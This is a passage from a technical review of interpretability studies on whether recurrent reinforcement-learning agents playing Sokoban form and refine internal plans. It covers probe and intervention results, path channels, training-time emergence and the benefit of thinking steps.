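Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans, using levels with one short solution and one long one. In the "Agent-Shortcut" levels, all the boxes and targets are in one region, and the agent can walk there by either of two paths. In the "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. They designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it, giving 200 levels per type.

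The edit added the probe's vector for "never" to squares along the short route at every step. On one square at the start of the long route, it also added the vector for the direction that leads down that route, until the agent had made that move. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used vectors from five randomly initialised probes. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation across the five random probes.

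| Layer edited | Agent path, trained probe | Agent path, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The box-route result in layer 3 is more convincing than the agent-path results, although the agent-path results look stronger. For the box route, the trained vectors worked four times out of five and the random ones almost never did. For the agent path, the five sets of random vectors had an average success rate of 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9, which is possible only if at least one set sent the agent the long way in about 70 per cent of levels or more. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can be enough to make the agent take the long one, since there are only two to choose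 from.

Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test in 2024. They used hard levels, where greedy play fails, and asked at individual time steps whether an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The two designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Handcrafted levels (Bush) | Hard levels (Taufeeque) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice offered | One short and one long solution, both valid | Any other direction, often a bad one |
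| Squares edited | Several along the short route and one on the long route | Only the current square of the box or agent |
| Size of edit | A fixed vector | Just enough to bring the logit to a target value |
| Success | Agent completes the level by the long route | Agent's action changes as the edit predicts |
| Box directions | 56 to 81 per cent | 49.3 per cent on average, 82.5 best case |
| Agent directions | 90 to 99 per cent | 7.1 per cent on average, 20.7 best case |

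The average counts every attempt to redirect a box. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that edits tended to fail when the new push would have left a box stuck, for example against a wall the box would later have to leave. They therefore added a best-case measure, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing an obvious deadlock.

Allowing three tries raises the score whatever the reason for the failures. If each try succeeded independently 49.3 per cent of the time, at least one of the three would succeed in 87 per cent of cases, slightly more than the 82.5 per cent that the researchers measured. For agent directions, the same calculation gives 20 per cent, close to the measured 20.7. We therefore can't conclude from the best-case figures that the agent was refusing bad moves. The 49 per cent average is safer to use, and it is still substantial for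 an edit to a single square while the rest of the activations still encode the old plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that the agent usually formed and followed a better plan once they stopped the edits.

The two studies' results for agent directions are harder to reconcile, at over 90 per cent in one and 7 per cent in the other. The agents were trained separately, so they may differ. But researchers found another possible reason when they examined the network without probes.

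### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues went back to the same network and examined its hidden state, the output that each layer passes on. The hidden state has 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, so it can be viewed as 96 maps of the board, called channels. They inspected all 96 and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box-right" channel, for instance, a strong activation on a square means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. (Some channels use a negative sign for this, and many are shifted by a square or two from the real board.)

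Twenty channels represent box movements in a single direction, 10 represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are called the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel holds the later push, and its activation moves to a short-term channel once the agent has made the earlier push. Bush and colleagues' concepts cover only the next push from each square, so a probe for them would miss the later push.

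The researchers also used the path channels to test whether the network depends on its plan, rather than only responding when someone edits it. They erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from a single observation. Erasing the path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels than other channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

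Editing the channels directly also changes behaviour more reliably than editing along a probe's vector. Under the best-case measure, the score rises from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent for box movements and from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes gave weight to channels that predict the agent's moves without causing them.

The remaining gap between box and agent movements has to do with how the network turns a plan into an action. Agent-movement channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box it pushes, and add a path from the agent to the box. Four further channels pick out the next move at the agent's square, and another four spread that move across the board, where the final layers read it. The agent-movement channels affect the action only while the agent is walking, and the researchers didn't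 restrict their test to those moments. In Bush and colleagues' Agent-Shortcut levels, the choice comes while the agent is walking towards the boxes, so an edit to its path is most likely to work. This difference in timing probably explains much of the gap between 7 per cent and 90 per cent.

Edits to the channels that hold only the next action succeed 99 to 100 per cent of the time, even though those channels contain no plan. A high intervention score is therefore evidence of a plan only if the edited representation also covers later moves.

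### Extending and pruning a route

A kernel is the small grid of weights with which a convolutional layer updates each square from its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend a route along its own direction. If r_x is the activation of a box-right channel on square x, counting from left to right, then in simplified form square x receives from its neighbours

k_f · r_{x−1} + k_b · r_{x+1}

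where k_f and k_b are both positive. The k_f term is the forward kernel. If a box on one square will go right, it will end up on the next square, so "right" spreads there too. The k_b term is the backward kernel, which extends a route back from a target towards a box. The real network spreads this over several channels and passes it through the gates of the ConvLSTM, but the pattern is the same.

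Suppose a corridor runs from left to right, with a box on square 1, open floor on squares 2 and 3, and a wall at square 4. At square 2 a second passage crosses the corridor and leads down to the target, some distance away. The agent has to push the box right once and then down. (It can reach the upper arm of the crossing by another way round.) The plan would form roughly like this:

1. The encoder's weights respond to the box and raise box-right on square 1. They also respond to the target and raise box-down on the square just above it.
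2. The forward kernel carries box-right to square 2 and then to square 3. A weaker "turn" kernel raises box-down on square 2. Meanwhile the backward kernel for box-down extends the target's route upward.
3. Both directions are now active on square 2. The weights between channels for different directions are negative, so the stronger activation suppresses the weaker. Kernels for going straight have larger weights than kernels for turning, so box-right wins at first.
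4. The wall produces a negative value of box-right on square 4. The backward kernel multiplies it by the positive weight k_b and passes it on, so box-right falls on square 3 and then on square 2.
5. With box-right low on square 2, nothing suppresses box-down there any longer. It rises and joins the route coming up from the target.

The kernels that extend a promising route also carry negative values back along a failed one, so the agent needs no separate mechanism for backtracking. After each push, the new observation cancels the part of the route the agent has just used.

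Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20×20 level, where a route growing from the target passed a junction, turned, and ran into a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall, and a different branch took over. When they forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad branch and tried to connect the route through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan lost more than half its activation just after the activation at a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85 per cent of cases for long-term channels but only 49 per cent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions.

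The kernels also explain why the network can't complete routes on zigzag levels larger than 15×15. The activations fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 lets the network solve these levels up to 25×25. But this account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

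Four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starts, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most of them showed clear suppression between directions. The kernels are useful for dating when these representations emerge in training, because a researcher can look for them in the weights of any checkpoint, however erratically it plays. Probe labels, by contrast, depend on what the agent does later in the episode.

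### Does the agent search?

Bush and colleagues argue that when the Sokoban agent's decoded plan changes to avoid plugging a corridor, or to resolve a conflict between two boxes, the agent must be predicting where its plan leads and judging the result. They also suggest that the agent's activations work as an implicit model of the environment, since the activations represent future actions and some of their effects.

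In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs of search and found none. They failed to train a probe for the value of each plan. They also found no correlation between the agent's use of thinking time and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examines on the same level. They saw plans change over time but no sign of several plans held at once. Their conclusion was tentative because the network might be searching with a different heuristic from the one they gave A*.

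The path-channel account settles part of this. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw both become active in the network before the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other. When they removed the weights through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active. The network therefore generates alternatives and selects among them, as the 2024 definition of search requires. Bush and colleagues were also right that routes grow from both ends.

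It is less clear what the network compares when it selects a route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by writing two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, it kept the shorter one. So the network keeps whichever route connects first, and when both were equally far from the target, it kept the one with the stronger activation. A short route usually connects first in normal play, and the agent appears to favor short routes. But the strength of a route's activation does not appear to reflect the penalty for each step, as an estimate of the route's reward would.

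Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the path channels to a learned value function, because activation spreads from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network selects the route with the stronger activation. They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. That claim seems stronger than the evidence supports. Activation strength shows whether a route is feasible and connected, but it is a poor estimate of the reward the route would bring. If the network never computes a separate number for each plan, it would also make sense that the value probe failed.

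The mechanism also doesn't fully explain Bush and colleagues' best examples. Negative values at walls explain why the network drops a route that runs into a wall, but not how it drops an open route that would trap the agent or strand another box. Taufeeque and colleagues mention that the network has heuristics for avoiding deadlocks, but they haven't traced them in the weights. Those heuristics could be predictions of what a plan leads to, or learned reflexes like the one in the first row of the earlier table. So far, there is good evidence that the finished agent builds, repairs and selects among routes, but weaker evidence that it predicts the wider consequences of following them.

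### Other agents and another game

Most of these results come from DRC(3,3), but both groups also looked at other networks. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in both DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1). DRC(9,1) runs only one tick per action, so repeated ticks within a step are not essential. Taufeeque and colleagues say their main findings also hold for the much smaller DRC(1,1), which makes only one ConvLSTM pass per action.

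Taufeeque and colleagues found that their ResNet causally represents its plan, but they did not reproduce their other main findings in it. Bush and colleagues present their own ResNet results as evidence of planning. A ResNet has no memory between steps, so it can revise a plan only from one layer to the next. The two reports needn't conflict, because the groups studied different, separately trained networks and define planning differently.

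There is much less evidence from outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues probed a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, a small grid version of the arcade game, and they describe the results as preliminary. Probing alone can show that the agent represents its future moves, but not that it uses them. The path-channel analysis covers only DRC agents in Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other architectures or games may lead to quite different algorithms. Plans that grow square by square are especially well suited to a network that represents the board as a grid and a game in which things move one square at a time.

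### A reanalysis by AI agents

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave six language-model agents the game Sokoban, an agent trained to play it, and the question of whether model-free agents form internal plans. Their system, Station, lets the language-model agents choose research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. These agents had no internet access and did not receive Bush and colleagues' results.

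Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original paper's main findings into eleven items: four about probing, four about how plans form and three about interventions. Over three runs, Station's reports recovered an average of 8.33 of the eleven, or 75.8 per cent. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent. Station did best on the probing items, but it did not find that plans grow from both boxes and targets.

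This gives some reassurance that the basic findings don't depend on how one team chose to analyse the data, but it is not an independent replication. Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, and the language models, which date from 2026, may have encountered the original paper in training. The scoring seems reliable, because an author of the original paper, who didn't know which system had written each report, agreed with the automated scores on 64 of 66 judgements. However, reports score higher for reproducing particular methods. One item on the list requires an intervention on specially built levels with a short and a long solution, so a different but equally good causal test would not count.

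None of the eleven items is about when the representations appeared. The agents received only one trained checkpoint, so they could not compare it with earlier ones.

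## When plan representations appear in the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues found that their agent began to represent its future moves early in training, well within the first 50 million of its 250 million transitions. It also became able to improve those plans with extra computation early in training. In a separate, much longer run, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the weights through which competing routes suppress each other took on their final pattern between 10 and 19 million transitions. No one seems to have repeated Bush and colleagues' two measurements on a second training run.

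### The probe curves

Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each of the 50 checkpoints, three layers and two concepts, which gives 300 scores. The bottom of the scale is just under 0.2, the score for always answering "never". At the other end are the scores for the finished agent, which follow from the class scores that Bush and colleagues list:

| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw square |
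|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Approach Direction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box Push Direction | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

At the end of training, box directions are easier to decode than agent directions in every layer, and easiest in layer 2. Class frequencies can't explain this difference, because box pushes are rarer than agent steps, which would lower the F1 for box directions.

For both concepts, most of the rise towards these final scores comes early. Bush and colleagues do not report that one concept or layer came first. They think the finished agent plans routes for the boxes and then fills in its own movements. If it also learned these skills in that order, the box curve should rise first. A fair comparison would have to allow for the different final scores, for instance by finding the checkpoint at which each curve is halfway between 0.2 and its final value.

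The checkpoints are a million transitions apart, so they would not show the order of changes that happened between them. That interval covers a lot of learning, about 3,100 weight updates if each training batch holds 16 stretches of 20 steps, as Bush and colleagues' settings suggest.

After 50 million transitions, the probe scores are still somewhat below those of the finished agent. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations improve slightly throughout training. They trained the finished agent's probes on three times as many episodes, but this probably explains little of the gap, since even 1,000 episodes supply over two million labelled squares for a probe with 160 weights. Part of the gap may also come from the agent's moves becoming more predictable, the confound discussed earlier. There are no probe scores between 50 and 250 million transitions, so the remaining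 improvement could have come steadily or all at once.

### How early "early" is

Bush and colleagues don't say exactly when the plan representations appear, so "early" can safely mean only "within the first fifth of training". Their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell linearly from 0.0004 to zero, so the first fifth of the transitions accounts for 36 per cent of the learning rate summed over the run. Learning would therefore probably slow somewhat after 50 million transitions, whatever the agent was learning.

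The fraction also depends on when the researchers chose to stop training. Fifty million transitions are 20 per cent of Bush and colleagues' run but 2.5 per cent of Taufeeque and colleagues'. The number of transitions is easier to compare between runs, although the two groups used different observations and step penalties, so their agents may learn different amounts from each transition. An episode lasts at most 120 steps, so even a representation that appears "early", at 50 million transitions, follows over 400,000 episodes of practice.

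### Short plans may come first

The two concepts cover the entire remainder of the episode, which suits the fully trained agent but may not suit one earlier in training. Suppose that after three million transitions an agent plans its next five moves well and nothing beyond them. Most of the directional labels on the board belong to later moves, so the probe would score badly, and the agent would appear from the curve to have hardly any plan.

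Bush and colleagues had a similar problem with their finished Mini PacMan agent, finding little evidence of Agent Approach Direction in its activations. Probes did better when the concept covered only the next 16 steps, and the agent often seemed to plan only as far as a nearby pill or ghost. Nobody has tried shorter horizons on the Sokoban checkpoints. If a five-step version of the concept became decodable well before the full version, the early rise in the curve would partly reflect plans getting longer.

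Whether probes detect a plan also depends on the form researchers test for. Bush and colleagues tested whether the finished Sokoban agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as the action it will take three steps from now. Probes that read a layer's entire cell state predicted these actions only slightly better than probes on the raw board, although they had 64 times as many weights as the 1x1 probes. If the researchers had tested only this concept, they would have concluded that no plan emerged at any point in training. An early agent could likewise hold a plan in a form that the square-by-square concepts don't capture.

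### When plans begin to improve with thinking

Bush and colleagues' second measurement concerns what the agent does with its plan. For each checkpoint, they used 1,000 episodes to calculate the gain in macro F1 between the first and fifteenth ticks of five thinking steps. This gain also appears early in training, for both agent and box movements.

The probe curve alone can't show whether a network improves its plan through repeated computation. Suppose the plans at two checkpoints both score 0.7 at the end of a normal step. The first network forms its full plan in a single pass, so it scores 0.7 at both the first tick and the fifteenth. The second starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.7 by extending and correcting its routes. The ordinary probe score is the same for both because it reflects only the information stored at the moment of measurement. The gain is zero for the first network and 0.2 for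 the second.

That computation might be simpler than planning. The network's memory is empty at the start of an episode, and information needs several ticks to cross the board, so some of the gain could come from the memory filling up. Some could also come from using probes trained on the last tick, which fit the first tick poorly. Comparing tick 3 with tick 15 would largely avoid both problems. Tick 3 is the last tick of the first step, when the agent would normally choose its first move.

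Another agent, DRC(9,1), trained for 100 million transitions, runs one tick per step, so every tick is the last of its step and the probes should fit them all. Its decoded plan still became more accurate over five thinking steps. But this agent had finished training, so the result shows only that accuracy can improve without a mismatch between probes and ticks.

The decoded plan can also become "more accurate" without becoming a better plan, because the labels are the moves the agent goes on to make. If the agent settles firmly on a bad route, the decoded plan will still match those moves very well. A rising score can therefore mean that the agent is committing to a route, that its plan is improving, or both. To measure plan quality without relying on the agent's later moves, researchers could count how often the decoded plan at each tick is a valid solution to the level, and repeat the count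 at each checkpoint. Bush and colleagues already picked out moments with valid plans in the finished agent as illustrations. Under either interpretation, the gain shows that some process was already revising the stored routes early in training.

### Competition between routes

Taufeeque and colleagues dated the competition between routes directly from the weights. They went back through the checkpoints of their run of two billion transitions and measured two averages over the kernels that connect the short-term path channels for boxes. One, s, is the average weight from each direction to itself. The other, c, is the average weight from one direction to another. Competition requires a positive s and a negative c, and they combined the two as

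W = (s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

For the first 10 million transitions, both averages stayed near zero and W was about −1. Between 10 and 19 million, s became positive and c negative. W reached +1 at 19 million transitions, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and stayed there. The weights kept growing in magnitude until s was about 0.5 and c about −0.2.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the change a rapid phase transition, but the formula makes it look sharper than it may have been. W equals +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small they are, so s = 0.001 and c = −0.001 give the same value as the weights at the end of training. The −1 at the start could likewise come from two tiny numbers with these signs reversed. The pattern of signs was therefore complete at 19 million transitions, but the weights may have become strong enough to decide between two routes only later.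 Removing the weights between directions at each checkpoint, as the researchers did in the finished network, would show when the competition starts to work.

They also write that the kernels that extend routes and the kernels that make routes compete emerge in distinct phases, but their measurements don't establish this. They tracked only s and c, and s mixes the two functions because the weights from a direction to itself also extend a route in a straight line.

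This date comes from the weights, not the agent's play, so it is less likely that Bush and colleagues' early rise came entirely from more predictable behaviour. This support is indirect because the two groups studied different runs and choosing between routes is only one part of planning. The channels may also have carried something other than routes in the least-trained networks.

Neither study shows how much this timing varies between training runs. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each of Taufeeque and colleagues' four other networks, compared with 38 in the original, but the researchers examined these four only after training. The networks could have developed similar numbers of channels at quite different speeds.

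### When the plan starts to affect moves

No one has reported editing the plans of early checkpoints, so it is unknown when stored plans begin to influence the agent's moves. This could happen later than the rise in probe accuracy. In the fully trained DRC(9,1), probes for box directions are somewhat more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits meant to send a box along a longer route succeed much more often in layer 6. If decoding and editing work best in different layers, plans may also become decodable and begin to influence moves at different points in training.

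One of Bush and colleagues' experiments on the fully trained DRC(3,3) would be a good starting point. It used 200 corridor levels that the agent always fails without thinking steps. In one version, they added the probe's vector for "the agent will step into the corridor here" at the entrance. In another, they added the vector for pushing the box aside. These edits could substitute for thinking steps, allowing the agent to solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

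In layer 2, the edit to the agent's path was highly successful, while the edit to the box's route did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the edit to the box's route worked much better than the edit to the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. A layer 2 edit that adds the entrance to the agent's planned path would then come early enough for the network to detect that a box must not be there.

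Repeating the same edits on each of the 50 checkpoints would show when that check began to work. The researchers would need to score the first push instead of the whole level, because an early agent might avoid the bad push and then fail for some other reason. If a checkpoint's path probe already scored well but the agent still blocked the corridor after the edit in layer 2, the agent would have learned to represent where it was going before it could use that representation to reject a move.

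## Whether the ability to plan appears at the same time

Sokoban agents start to benefit from thinking steps early in training, at roughly the same time as their plan representations appear. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that their agent uses those representations to plan. It probably does, but the timing is weak evidence because so much else improves in the same period. The benefit from thinking steps can also shrink while an agent gets better at planning.

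### Why thinking steps should help a planner

In the thinking-step test, the network plays each level twice, once normally and once after several thinking steps. During these steps, researchers keep feeding it the opening board so that its memory updates. The weights are the same in both attempts, so apart from chance, any difference in the share of levels solved comes from the extra computation.

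A planner should benefit from extra time if its plan is still unfinished when it has to make its first move. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. Suppose a route is 20 squares long and each end grows by one square per tick (the real speed varies). The two ends meet on the tenth tick, which falls in the fourth step, after the agent has already made three moves. Those moves often do no harm, since the agent can walk back. But some pushes are irreversible, so extra time should matter most on levels where an early push looks good but makes the level unsolvable.

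*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), the workshop version of the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, reports that the finished agent solved 76.6 per cent of 50,000 medium levels without extra thinking steps and 81.3 per cent with six. More than six steps didn't help further. The levels that the agent solved only with extra thinking had longer optimal solutions on average.

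Thinking also made the agent less greedy on levels where greed had caused it to fail. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not without them, thinking made it place the first three boxes on targets later. Across all levels, thinking made it place every box sooner. In one level, the agent without thinking steps starts by pushing a nearby box one square to the right. By the time it goes back for a second box, it can no longer get a third one onto its target. After thinking, it moves the second box first and solves the level.

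Extra ticks might also help an agent that relies on a heuristic, so the benefit alone doesn't establish planning, even in the finished agent. Bush and colleagues therefore looked at whether the benefit develops together with the plan representations.

### The comparison across checkpoints

Bush and colleagues tested each of their 50 checkpoints on 1,000 medium levels, with and without five thinking steps, and counted how many more levels it solved with the steps. They plotted this count against the macro F1 of the checkpoint's final-layer probes, and the two rise together. They describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. They conclude that the agent begins to benefit reliably from extra computation only once its final-layer representations of future moves are sufficiently formed. The plots for the other two layers show the same relationship.

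A second plot uses plan refinement (the gain in macro F1 over the fifteen ticks of thinking) in place of the probe score. Checkpoints that can improve their plans during thinking steps also solve more levels when given those steps.

The plot with refinement is the better evidence, because a high probe score doesn't show that a network can improve its plan. Refinement and the thinking benefit are also both measured by comparing a checkpoint with itself, which removes some of the effect that general improvement in play has on any raw score.

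But Bush and colleagues' count still includes some of that improvement. They counted the levels that the agent fails by default but solves with thinking steps, without subtracting the levels that it solves by default but fails with thinking steps. In Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' finished agent, six thinking steps gained 6.87 per cent of medium levels and lost 2.23 per cent, a net gain of 4.64 percentage points. Counting only the gains would overstate the improvement by almost half.

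The problem could be worse at early checkpoints, because the agent plays more erratically then. Suppose thinking steps didn't improve the agent's chances, and it solved each level with probability p on each attempt, with or without them, independently. A share p(1 − p) of levels would then count as newly solved, and an equal share as newly failed. If p were 5 per cent, 4.75 per cent of levels would be newly solved, and if p were 30 per cent, 21 per cent would be.

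Real agents are much less random than this, since a level that is easy on one attempt is usually easy on the other, but the count of newly solved levels would still tend to grow as the agent improved, until it solved about half the levels. The agent in the longer run solved 47.9 per cent of medium levels after 100 million transitions, so Bush and colleagues' agent probably spent most or all of its first 50 million in the range where this effect pushes the count up. They don't report how many levels each checkpoint lost. Subtracting those from the newly solved levels would show how much of the rise is a real benefit.

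### The longer run

The expanded version of the workshop paper has curves that don't share this problem. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the net change, subtracting the share of levels that the agent solved with no thinking steps from the share it solved with eight. They followed it through the whole of their run, which lasted 2,002,944,000 transitions. (They had meant to stop at two billion, but made a rounding error.)

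Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million transitions, or 3.5 per cent of the run. It grew a little more until about 200 million, then stayed roughly constant on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The workshop version reports the same 70 million figure and the same decline on medium levels, but describes the benefit on hard levels as still increasing as training went on. The two versions therefore differ on whether the agent's ability to use extra time on hard levels stopped growing after a tenth of training. The expanded version seems the better guide because it is more specific about when the curve changes.

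The agent meanwhile kept getting better at the game:

| Transitions | Unfiltered levels solved unaided (%) | Medium levels solved unaided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4 | 47.9 |
| 500 million | 97.9 | 66.6 |
| 1 billion | 99.2 | 70.4 |
| 2 billion | 99.3 | 76.6 |

The agent gained another 29 percentage points on medium levels after 100 million transitions, without becoming any more dependent on thinking steps.

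The last checkpoint in Bush and colleagues' comparison is at 50 million transitions. If their run resembled this one, their plots cover only the period when probe scores and thinking benefit were both rising. The two measures would probably diverge later in training, since probe scores are somewhat higher in the finished agent than at 50 million transitions, while the benefit on medium levels should eventually start to fall. Extending the plots to the end of the run would test this, but it's hard to say when the divergence would occur because the two runs differ in length and in how the learning rate declines.

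The longer run allows one comparison between a mechanism and the benefit in the same network. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the weights that let routes compete reached their final pattern of signs at 19 million transitions. Most of the benefit from thinking steps was present by 70 million. We would expect that order if competition between routes helps the agent use extra time. But 70 million is roughly where the benefit stops rising steeply, and nobody has reported when the steep rise began, so the agent may have gained something from thinking steps before the routes could compete.

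### What a shared rise can show

Two quantities that rise early in training and then level off will correlate strongly even if they have nothing to do with each other. Take two invented curves, measured every million transitions from 1 to 50:

A(t) = 1 − e^(−t/5),  B(t) = 1 − e^(−t/15)

A reaches half its ceiling after 3.5 million transitions, and B takes about three times as long, at 10.4 million. They are related only in that both depend on t, yet their correlation over the 50 checkpoints is 0.90.

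Any measure that rises slowly during training will seem to depend on one that rises quickly when the two are plotted against each other, even if it doesn't. When A has reached 0.5, B is only at 0.21, and when A has reached 0.9, B is at 0.54. On a scatter plot, B therefore seems to start rising quickly only once A is well developed, which is very close to how Bush and colleagues describe the relation between the thinking benefit and the plan representations.

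The correlation may still reflect a real connection. If the agent does plan with these representations, the plots should look as they do, and if the benefit had appeared long before the representations, that would have been a serious problem for their account. But the comparison is a weak test, because many false accounts would also predict these plots.

An easy check would be to plot the thinking benefit against something else the agent learns early, such as how accurately its value output predicts its return. If that accuracy tracked the thinking benefit as closely as the plan probes do, the original plot would show only that the agent was learning.

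Statisticians often remove a shared trend before correlating two series. The simplest way is to correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next instead of the values, but this fails for curves like A and B, whose changes both start large and shrink towards zero. The correlation between those changes is also 0.90. A better method is to fit a smooth curve to each measure and correlate the residuals. We could then test whether a checkpoint with unusually good plans for its stage of training also benefits unusually much from thinking.

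With 1,000 levels, the deviations from a smooth curve would be mostly noise. If a checkpoint newly solves 5 per cent of levels, the standard error of that figure is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, which is probably larger than most real deviations. On the 50,000 medium levels that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used, the standard error would be about 0.1 points.

More training runs could show whether the two developments stay together when training goes differently, which even 50 checkpoints of a single run can't show. Researchers could date the representation and the benefit in each run and see whether runs that are late with one are late with the other. Five runs might be enough for a clear answer, because if the dates were unrelated, the two orderings would agree perfectly only once in 120 times. Taufeeque and colleagues trained five networks of each type from different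 random starts, but their thinking curves seem to come from the one DRC(3,3) that they studied in detail.

Researchers can also compare levels within a single checkpoint instead of across training. If thinking helps because it improves the plan, the levels that the agent solves only with thinking steps should be those where the decoded plan changes from a failing route to a working one during those steps. On levels that the agent fails either way, the plan should stay bad. The weights are the same for every level, so a shared trend over training can't produce this pattern. It could still arise if some levels are easier in every respect, so researchers would want to compare levels of similar solution length.

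Interventions would give the most direct evidence. In the finished agent, writing part of the right plan into the activations can substitute for thinking steps. The reverse experiment would let a checkpoint think for five steps and then, just before its first move, erase what the path channels had accumulated. Because the memory is empty at the start of an episode, this would return those channels to the state they would have been in without thinking. If the benefit of thinking works through the plan, it should mostly disappear, and erasing an equal number of other channels should do much less damage. Repeating this at each checkpoint would show whether the benefit depends on the plan from the start, or begins as something else, such as memory that needs a few ticks to fill, and only later comes to depend on the plan.

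### Why a smaller benefit can go with better planning

The thinking benefit can fall simply because the agent solves more levels unaided. Here is an invented example of one agent at two points in training:

| Invented numbers | Solved unaided (%) | Solved with thinking steps (%) | Thinking benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Later checkpoint | 70 | 75 | 5 |

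The later checkpoint solves more levels than the earlier one, both with and without thinking, but thinking raises its success rate by half as much. This smaller benefit does not show that planning has deteriorated, because thinking prevents the same share of failures at both checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint fails 60 per cent of levels without thinking, and thinking reduces this by 10 percentage points, or one in six failures. The later one fails 30 per cent, and thinking reduces this by 5 points, also one in six.

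The benefit of extra thinking time may have declined on medium levels because the agent had fewer failures left to correct. Taufeeque and colleagues' agent failed 52.1 per cent of medium levels at 100 million transitions and 23.4 per cent at the end of training. Even if extra time had kept solving the same share of the failed levels, the benefit would have more than halved. We'd expect that share to drop somewhat, because the levels still unsolved late in training are more difficult. On hard levels, where the benefit didn't decline, the finished agent still fails 57 per cent of the time, which leaves far more failures to correct.

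Reporting the share of failures rescued, alongside the raw difference, would partly correct for this. It wouldn't help with agents for which the test hardly works. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, with an F1 of 84.5 per cent, represents its future box moves about as readably as their DRC agent does. But it has no memory between steps, so its thinking benefit is zero by construction.

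DRC(1,9) plans by all of Bush and colleagues' other tests, and its plans become more accurate during thinking steps. Yet five thinking steps let it solve only an extra 0.8 per cent of medium levels, which would be eight levels if they used the same 1,000 as before. DRC(9,1), trained for the same 100 million transitions, gains 5.3 per cent. Perhaps nine ticks per step are already enough for DRC(1,9) to finish most plans before it moves. Or perhaps a single layer can't form good plans for medium levels however long it has, which would fit with its lower solve rate on ordinary unseen levels, 84.9 per cent against 94.2 for DRC(9,1). Either way, a checkpoint with no measurable benefit from thinking steps may still be planning.

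The result also depends on how many thinking steps researchers allow. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to play larger levels than it had trained on. It solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, while solving another took 128. Bush and colleagues used five steps at every checkpoint, but a network that builds its routes slowly early in training might need more before thinking makes any difference. We therefore can't tell from their curve whether an agent that didn't improve needed more steps or couldn't benefit from them.

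### Pacing

The agent may also learn to give itself extra time to plan. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walks around and returns to where it started without touching a box, which they call pacing. They suggested that training encourages pacing because the agent's plan improves while it walks, even though each step lowers the reward by 0.1 and pacing does nothing to the puzzle. In one level, the agent goes back and forth several times before its first push. When given six thinking steps, it walks straight to the first box and then plays the same solution.

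In the expanded version, Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels. Most began within the first five steps of an episode, when the plan is least complete. Making the agent think for six steps before moving removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the agent was about to enter a cycle of N steps, they also tried giving it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, its next 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution, were identical to those it would have taken after the cycle.

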